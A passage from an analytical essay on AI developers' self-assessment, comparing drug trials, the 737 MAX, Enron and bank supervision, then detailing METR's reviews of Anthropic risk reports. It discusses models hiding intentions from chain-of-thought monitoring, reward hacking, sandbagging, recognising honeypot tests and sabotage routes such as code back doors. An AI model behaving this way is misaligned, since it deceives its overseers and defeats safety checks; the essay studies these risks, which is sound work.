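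### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

The slant Goldman noted in company-funded cancer research is part of a much larger pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

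Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

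They then looked for the cause with the standard tools for judging how well researchers ran a study, which check, for example, how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they left out inconvenient outcomes. Company studies were no worse on these points and did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. So a careful reader using these tools would probably have passed the company's trial, and might even have preferred it. The tools also didn't check whether a study's conclusions fitted its results, and in industry-sponsored studies they fitted less often.

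Sound trials can still mislead people if some of them stay unpublished. Suppose a company runs 20 flawless trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, and by chance its drug comes out ahead in 10. If the company publishes those 10 and only 4 of the others, journal readers will see its drug come out ahead in 10 of 14 trials, and they won't find a mistake in any of them.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials of exactly the same drugs with different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, the gap can't be explained by companies funding the drugs they have good reason to think are better. The observable features of the trials didn't explain it either, but selective publication was important. In one example described by ScienceBlog,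 the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker had funded alone, and in 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but the wider study follows the same pattern.

Newer trials still tend to favour their sponsors' products. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of those years, 92% of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. This difference doesn't prove that funding biased the results, because companies may share the cost of testing their less promising drugs.

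The companies that paid for these studies often also decided what to compare and what to publish. An AI developer has the same freedom over its own tests. Oostrom thinks pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they run it, may overcome the bias in medicine. Evaluators could also announce their tests of AI models in advance.

The incentives look worse in AI than in drug trials. A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect, which careless work can obscure. A developer testing for dangerous behaviour usually hopes to find nothing, and a careless test is quite likely to find nothing. Drug trials that look for side effects would be a closer comparison, but the Cochrane review could use only four papers on harms. Its estimate ranged from 36% fewer favourable results in company studies to almost three times as many, which is too wide a range to support either side.

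### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

In the United States, an aircraft maker's own employees help certify that its aircraft are safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates this work to them under a programme that Congress mandated, and it supervises the result. The reasoning, which many AI developers would recognise, is that Boeing's engineers know more about its aircraft than any official can.

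Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS reacted to false sensor readings. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*.

In a preliminary report quoted by Good Morning America, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. This made MCAS look less like a new system, and the committee concluded that Boeing had wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. According to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the final report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency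 among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, so it was not bipartisan. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* puts production pressures first among the five problems the committee identified.

The regulator had the legal authority to examine MCAS, but how closely it looked depended partly on how Boeing had classified the software. AI developers have a similar influence when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety framework, because models below the threshold need fewer safeguards and often get less scrutiny. An error at that stage can make everyone involved later less careful, including people who would have found the problem if they had looked.

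More knowledge inside the FAA might not have been enough to protect passengers. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The committee also stressed that the aircraft complied with the rules, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, called it "compliant and not safe". The external rules therefore failed to protect passengers, either because they were poor or because the people applying them didn't know what they were approving.

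Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the certification system was not broken but could improve. He had a point, since American airliners became extremely safe partly because manufacturers were delegated some of the work, and two crashes don't show that government inspectors would have done better. Congress kept the delegation and passed a law to reform it. A senator pointed out at a Senate hearing that a panel of experts who later reviewed the programme had thanked both Boeing and the FAA for making its report possible, so even an outside review of this kind depends on help from the people under review.

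Amodei's proposal for AI regulation is modelled on the FAA, so the 737 MAX is directly relevant. The aircraft went wrong even though aviation has advantages that AI lacks: engineers broadly agree on how to measure whether a wing will hold, airlines fly millions of flights a year, and investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed. A body that licensed AI models would at first have few agreed tests and almost no accident record to learn from.

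### Enron and the auditors' overseer

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept out of its main accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts. Enron had chosen Andersen and in 2000 paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

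Employees of Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as investigators began to examine the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. Andersen had thousands of other clients to lose, and that didn't stop its employees from destroying the documents. This counts against an argument often made for trusting auditors hired by the companies they audit, which is that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client.

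One scandal can't show that the fees caused the bad audits, but Duflo and colleagues cite some better evidence from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. This result is slightly encouraging for internal evaluators, because it suggests that people inside a firm can judge better if their job keeps them away from the customers.

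In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of American public companies under a new private, non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. The law restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress didn't require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial markets regulator wanted it to.

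Congress therefore created a check on the auditors without changing who hires them, while Gujarat changed who hires them in 2015 but left out the checks. The audited firm hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, except the one in their own trial.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. Accounting is easier to oversee because accountants follow detailed common rules and hidden debts eventually fall due. Enron's collapse showed that its audits had been wrong. But an evaluator who wrongly approves an AI model may never find out, because the model may never encounter the situation in which it would do harm, or its developer may replace it first.

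### Examiners inside the banks

Bank supervision is probably the closest existing parallel to embedded assessment, though it is much larger than METR's team of six at Anthropic. American regulators keep examiners permanently in the offices of all the large banks. The biggest banks have hundreds of examiners and a dozen or more examinations under way at any time, according to the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks that has often complained about such supervision.

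Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested whether bank examiners learn anything that an outsider couldn't. They tried to predict the confidential ratings that supervisors gave to 2,593 American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023, using all the available financial and market data. The public data explained 70% to 80% of the variation. The differences between the actual and predicted ratings had predictive value of their own, so the examiners seem to have learned something real from their visits, their talks with managers and the confidential documents they read.

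That is good evidence for working on site, although it also suggests that someone with only the public figures could learn most of what an on-site examiner would. An outsider with only public information about an AI company would probably learn less, because banks have to publish far more about their finances than developers publish about their models.

Supervisors also typically identify a troubled bank before it fails, according to *Supervising Failing Banks* by Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), as summarised in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference held jointly with the Bank Policy Institute. Supervisors' examinations make banks admit losses sooner, and their orders limit the risks a bank can take and the money it can pay out. Stricter supervision leads to more closures and faster ones. When supervisors step in earlier, the bank's failure costs the deposit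 insurance fund less, but credit becomes harder to get.

These benefits depend on legal powers as well as access. An examiner can order a bank to change what it does. The examiners are also well funded. The three main federal agencies together spent or budgeted about $3.9 billion for bank supervision in a year around 2019 and 2020.

Nevertheless, the supervisors didn't prevent the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, lists weak supervision as one of many factors in the crisis, but reports only that some analyses have identified capture as one potential cause. FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs* goes much further and presents capture as a contributing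 factor that GAO had established.

Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, blames the 2008 financial crisis more on the rules than on supervisors. He writes that supervisory failures undoubtedly played a role, but that there was a fair degree of consensus that the main problem was inadequate and outdated rules (Tarullo 2026). When Silicon Valley Bank and others failed in 2023, critics focused on the supervisors, and a congressional subcommittee called its hearing "A Failure of Supervision". If Tarullo is right about 2008, even a completely independent examiner would have been applying standards that allowed too much risk. An embedded AI evaluator who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework faces the same problem if that framework allows too much risk.

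Nobody has measured how much working inside a bank makes an examiner more lenient. GAO has criticised the safeguards at several agencies. It warned that weaknesses in the Federal Reserve's ethics policies might make them less effective at preventing regulatory capture. It also found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and examines thousands of banks, had no process for recording where departing examiners went to work next. An examiner who hopes for a job at the bank has a reason to go easy on it, regardless of who employs her now. The same temptation exists in AI, where evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people.

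The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the national banks, planned to move its resident examiners out of the banks' offices. In 2017 its acting head, Keith Noreika, paused the plan. He told Financial Advisor (*Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*) that he didn't believe an on-site presence leads to capture. Noreika was a former bank lawyer about to return to the private sector, which gives some reason to doubt his impartiality, but the study of bank ratings suggests that moving the examiners out could have deprived them of useful information. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation instead rotates the examiners in charge of its bank examinations. This keeps someone on site and makes long friendships less likely, though each new examiner has to get to know the bank.

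Regulators keep the ratings confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run on the bank. A depositor therefore can't tell whether an examiner missed a problem or found it and failed to act. METR's staff have much less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank, but they can publish their conclusions, subject to Anthropic's limited right to remove information.

Researchers can also compare bank ratings with what later happened to thousands of banks, some of which failed, and this is how they know that the examiners' private information is useful. Nobody can yet do this for judgements about catastrophic AI risk, because there are few such judgements and no catastrophes to compare them with. The nearest substitute is to check whether outsiders who examined a developer's own risk assessment found mistakes that the developer accepted.

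## What happened when outsiders checked Anthropic's own risk assessments?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments of its own models. Each time, METR's staff read unpublished Anthropic material and then said publicly whether they agreed with the assessment. The reviews are the closest AI equivalent to the surprise visits in Gujarat, although METR had to rely mostly on evidence that Anthropic had collected.

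| What METR reviewed (date of review) | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Did METR accept the rating? | METR's view of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot report on sabotage (October 2025) | Very low | Yes | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Very low | Yes | Weak in several places |
| February section on automated research (May 2026) | Very low | Yes | Too weak to support the rating |
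| August section on automated research (November 2026) | Low | Yes | The public version understated how much research had sped up |

METR accepted every rating but grew more critical of the arguments. This may be partly because the last two arguments were about a different subject, automated research, where Anthropic's best tests had saturated and the company had to rely more on judgement.

### A pilot report on sabotage

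In 2025 Anthropic wrote a practice version of an argument that its own rules might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of what Anthropic calls sabotage, in which one of its models acts against the company's intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. They mainly studied Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

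According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model hiding a back door in code for a later model to use, or corrupting the data used to train its successor. Anthropic made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

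METR started work on 20 August 2025. It read the full report, a draft of an internal review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on.

One of these assumptions was about the chain of thought, the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer, which Anthropic checks for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may just learn to leave them out. METR asked whether this had happened to Opus 4, and Anthropic answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an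 account of how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

This is the clearest case in the series of an outsider getting a fact corrected. Anthropic's staff found the evidence, but only after an outsider asked a second time.

The correction mattered because Anthropic relied on the chain of thought to rule out hidden motives. It argued that a model would have to work out a deceptive plan without writing anything down, which a model as unreliable as Opus 4 probably couldn't do. METR replied that hiding a goal may not take any planning, because training could give a model the habit of never mentioning certain aims. A model might also recognise a test without any written reasoning, and could then behave well in Anthropic's tests for reasons that don't appear in the transcripts. METR thought all this unlikely in Opus 4, because its abilities were limited and earlier models had given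 little cause for alarm, but it lowered its confidence slightly.

Another disagreement was about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught. Mentions of cheating in the chain of thought then fell at the same rate as cheating in the code, and Anthropic argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating. METR didn't think Anthropic had explained why. Suppose detected cheating falls from 100 cases to 20 and detected mentions fall from 50 to 10. Both fall by 80%, which could happen because the model mostly stopped cheating or because it learned to hide the cheating and the mentions equally well.

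Anthropic had also calibrated its auditing methods with planted flaws, which its auditors found. METR thought these trials revealed little about whether the auditors would notice something rare or subtle, because the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Collins has the same worry about artificial pulses in gravitational wave detectors.

The final review lists 12 issues, ten about the reasoning and two about missing information. METR thought none of them was serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier draft listed 23 issues. Some of the final 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 were dropped, many because Anthropic changed its report in response.

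METR's check had limits too. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic agreed and advertised for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's, which is a little reassuring.

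### The internal review of the same report

Two members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, also reviewed the pilot report, and Anthropic published their review alongside METR's. The internal and external reviewers both endorsed the rating, doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every criticism. They say that drafting the report and working with both teams led to major revisions in their picture of the threats, and to changes in training meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and readable.

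The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two teams had worked independently. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR had started, so METR knew the internal team's views before reaching its own conclusions. Both teams also depended on Anthropic for most of their evidence, so their errors were probably correlated.

METR's clearest advantage here was that it could vouch for things an employee can't credibly confirm. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR confirmed that they were small, that Anthropic had marked where each one occurred, and that they mostly concerned technical details useful to competitors, and it judged them justified. METR also asked whether any employee had used the company's whistleblowing channels to complain about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its policy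 related to sabotage.

### Opus 4.6 and a few quiet weeks

Anthropic completed its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had more trouble with how Anthropic reached it. It thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis or experiments. Its main concern was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have recognised them as tests, and METR noted some mild misbehaviour that they had missed, which made it think there might be more. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it disguises misaligned reasoning.

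METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was useful evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model. It is also stronger against some dangers than others. If a model caused a major incident once a week on average, the chance of four quiet weeks would be about 2%. If it did so once a year, the chance would be

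e^(−4/52) ≈ 0.93.

So a month without known incidents is strong evidence against frequent problems but almost none against rare ones. It is also evidence only against problems that people would notice, and Anthropic took about three months to discover the first attack by its models on a real organisation.

On 3 March Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews and advised readers to rely on the first. This is good advice for anyone asking whether a developer can be the sole judge, because the first review covers the February report, which Anthropic thought was good enough before METR had criticised it. The revised report had already benefited from METR's help.

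### A section that didn't support its conclusion

METR gave its harshest verdict in May 2026, on the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* addresses the claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR saw additional unpublished material for this review and also used some it had received for an earlier one.

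Anthropic had relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the wording was a problem, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

That miscount was a clear but minor error. With 15 answers instead of 16, the margin of error calculated earlier grows only from 17% to 18%. The survey's other faults did much more damage.

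METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research and had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. Six months later, the main dispute was over the size of that speed-up.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating only because of other evidence available since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating an important field. The gaps METR found in Anthropic's argument would have been more serious with a more capable model, because the same weak survey might have produced the same reassuring answer.

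Anthropic prepared a revised section, and METR again published a separate review of each version. METR recommended that later surveys have more respondents and finer answer options, and that Anthropic report other measures that would show a change earlier.

### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

By the summer, METR staff disagreed about the speed-up. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding tools alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He noted that some of his colleagues rejected his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he was right, that would not by itself show that Anthropic had reached its threshold, which is about the rate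 of AI progress rather than researchers' output.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic needed to be right about this because its safety plans are tied to that threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company crosses it, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

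METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this version put Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

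The public sentence was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company felt. Someone whose best guess is 1.9, and who is 95% confident that the true figure is between 1.3 and 2.8, should give roughly a 40% chance to its being above two, assuming a bell curve for the logarithm of the speed-up. Anthropic's chance would be somewhat lower, because it leaned towards thinking its estimate was too high. Readers who see only "not yet two" will probably assume much more certainty than that, and many will imagine a figure like 1.3. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors about "early signs" that AI was accelerating research, which understates a speed-up of nearly two times.

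METR published its review of this section on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The risk can be low even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning. Faster research doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it leaves less time to find a model's flaws before that model helps to build the next.

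### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, which its staff had worked on at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and a study of internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. This project was separate from the embedded assessment that METR began in October.

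METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of this comes from a single index of capabilities, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

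That interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

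The public couldn't have done this analysis because it requires the scores of three models that Anthropic finished between July and October and never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress has continued at its old rate, apart from one jump. The unreleased models' scores rule that out. By his account, Anthropic's published estimates had already reached at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 in a system card for one of its smaller models, so METR's 1.9 continued a trend in the company's own figures.

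The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine. METR was confident that it wasn't faster growth in training computation. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain.

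That share affects whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, as the threshold requires. If the speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI on its own has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the earlier rate, which is below two. But Anthropic's rule compares progress with the years 2018 to 2024, and METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If AI had already made progress a fifth faster during METR's base period than in those earlier years, the figure becomes 1.72 × 1.2, or about 2.06, and Anthropic is over the line. Two people with the same data could come down on different sides. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was commenting on her colleagues' report, read it together with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

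Some of the other evidence was weaker. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR got this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. In May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, and these answers have similar weaknesses, although METR used them alongside much other data. A factor of 12 for individual employees is compatible with a factor of two for the models, because experiments still take time to run.

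METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. It also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries a German translation of METR's statement that Anthropic had removed a large part of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of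 the redactions clearly without revealing their contents.

This was a big change from the pilot report a year earlier, when METR had thought that publishing the removed details would add little transparency or might do harm. Now METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together, and other experts might have read it differently.

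Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give other developers "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

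His argument is good for some of the material. If a particular training method makes research faster, publishing it could speed up every developer, and people who fear an uncontrolled race have the most reason to keep it quiet. The argument is much weaker for the estimates. KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Knowing that a company's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, rather than "less than two", wouldn't help a competitor much in copying the speedup. Anthropic could have published the number in its August report while keeping the method secret.

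McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy. Five days later, the company indicated in revised investor documents that the threshold should count as reached. METR's work may have contributed to that conclusion, or Anthropic might have reached it anyway, since it had been warning about the threshold before METR published.

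### What the disagreements were about

METR's questions exposed two clear factual errors, one about the training pressure on Opus 4 and the other a miscounted survey answer. Both made the risk look smaller than the evidence justified. One would expect people who hope for good news to err in this direction, but two errors are too few to establish a pattern. If errors were equally likely in either direction, both would understate the risk a quarter of the time.

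Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, as were 10 of the 12 issues in the pilot review. Anthropic and METR often had the same test results but differed over what those results could rule out. METR could rarely prove Anthropic wrong on these points, but it could show that a conclusion depended on an assumption Anthropic hadn't defended, such as that a model would have to plan its deception in writing. Longino expects this kind of criticism from people outside a community. Such criticism doesn't require a new experiment, though several of METR's recommendations were for experiments that would settle the matter.

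The August dispute was largely about wording, and no numbers needed correcting, but the wording may have misled the public more than either factual error did. Anthropic's scientists were candid about the uncertainty in the private report, so they had apparently done their job well. The problem was the difference between what they wrote for people with access and what the company told everyone else, which an outsider could find only by reading both versions.

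Even without seeing the evidence, it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's models were improving considerably faster in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, and that a factor of about two is a fair summary. METR reported a higher figure than the company's public claim, and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration when it began. The finding is more believable because it surprised METR and concerned a company whose cooperation METR needs. Anthropic also broadly agreed with METR afterwards. The 80% share and the lack of bottlenecks are less certain, because the evidence for them is mostly hidden and METR itself thinks that it can be read in more than one way.

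METR's agreement that the risks were low is harder to weigh. By Goldman's test, its value depends on how readily METR would endorse a mistaken rating. Suppose METR would endorse 95% of correct ratings and 60% of mistaken ones. Someone who was 90% sure of Anthropic's rating should become about 93% sure after METR endorsed it. If METR would endorse only 10% of mistaken ratings, that person should become about 99% sure. Nobody knows the true figure, and it can't be estimated from these four reviews because METR never rejected a rating in them. The best sign that METR doesn't agree automatically is its statement in May that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

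All four reviews came from METR, so they can't expose a mistaken assumption that METR and Anthropic share. Another evaluator with the same access might have found different faults or none.

These outside reviews also cover only one company, which invited them. When Anthropic published the pilot report, it knew of no other developer that had written a complete argument of this kind, so METR had nothing comparable to review elsewhere. A developer that expected an embarrassing verdict would have had less reason to volunteer. The mistakes METR found at Anthropic are therefore no reason to assume that competitors who have shown their reasoning to nobody make fewer.

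## Are outside evaluators able to judge these systems competently?

METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's safety arguments, but mostly by reading evidence that Anthropic had collected. A sceptic could accept that outsiders make good critics and still doubt that they can measure a frontier system themselves. Outsiders usually have far less time with a model than its developers do, and little data on how it behaves in everyday use. But some of the doubts about outside tests apply equally to the developer's own tests.

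### What no tester can show

A model that breaks into a test computer can clearly break into computers of that sort. Testers learn much less when it fails, because someone else might have got it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

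In a published test, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A bigger sample doesn't show how a model would perform with different tools or instructions. If Larch, the invented model, fails at all 100 attempted break-ins, its testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3% with their tools and instructions, but the rate could be 71% with someone else's.

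An outsider therefore doesn't need to be better than the developer's staff at everything. If she gets Larch to do something its developer thought it couldn't do, she has shown that it can, and the experimenter's regress doesn't arise because anyone can read the log. If she finds nothing, the strength of her result depends on her skill and the time she had, so a developer deserves little credit for announcing that an outsider spent a few days with its model and found nothing alarming.

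How skilled testers need to be depends on the danger. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers only need to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They consider this possible in principle, especially if testers can use versions without safety training and attackers can't. Testers can probably beat amateurs easily but may struggle against a hostile state's specialists, whose capabilities are secret. Developers and nonprofits both have to guess at those capabilities, though a government institute may know more about them.

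A model that acts on its own is harder to test, because it might use abilities that no tester has discovered. It might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes train a model to show its full ability, but only at tasks for which they have examples. Tests called honeypots give a model the chance to do harm when nobody seems to be watching. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots can expose a misaligned model but can "never provide robust evidence of alignment".

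That claim seems too strong. If a honeypot test has caught nine planted flaws out of ten, a clean result is some evidence that a model is sound. They also considered only methods that observe behaviour, so researchers who learn to read a model's internal workings might do better. But their objection is stronger now than in 2024, because models have become better at recognising honeypot tests.

In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. In a summary in METR's *Notes*, they report that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like a honeypot. Such a model could perform as well as it can on capability tests and behave perfectly on alignment tests. The summary doesn't show that any model does this deliberately,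 but a developer that relies on good behaviour in alignment tests now has to explain why the model wouldn't have recognised them.

Insiders have an advantage because they can build tests from their company's own work, and those tests should look less fake. Outsiders could do the same if the developer gave them the material.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model has an even chance of completing. METR estimates this by giving the model a set of software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged that set in January from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

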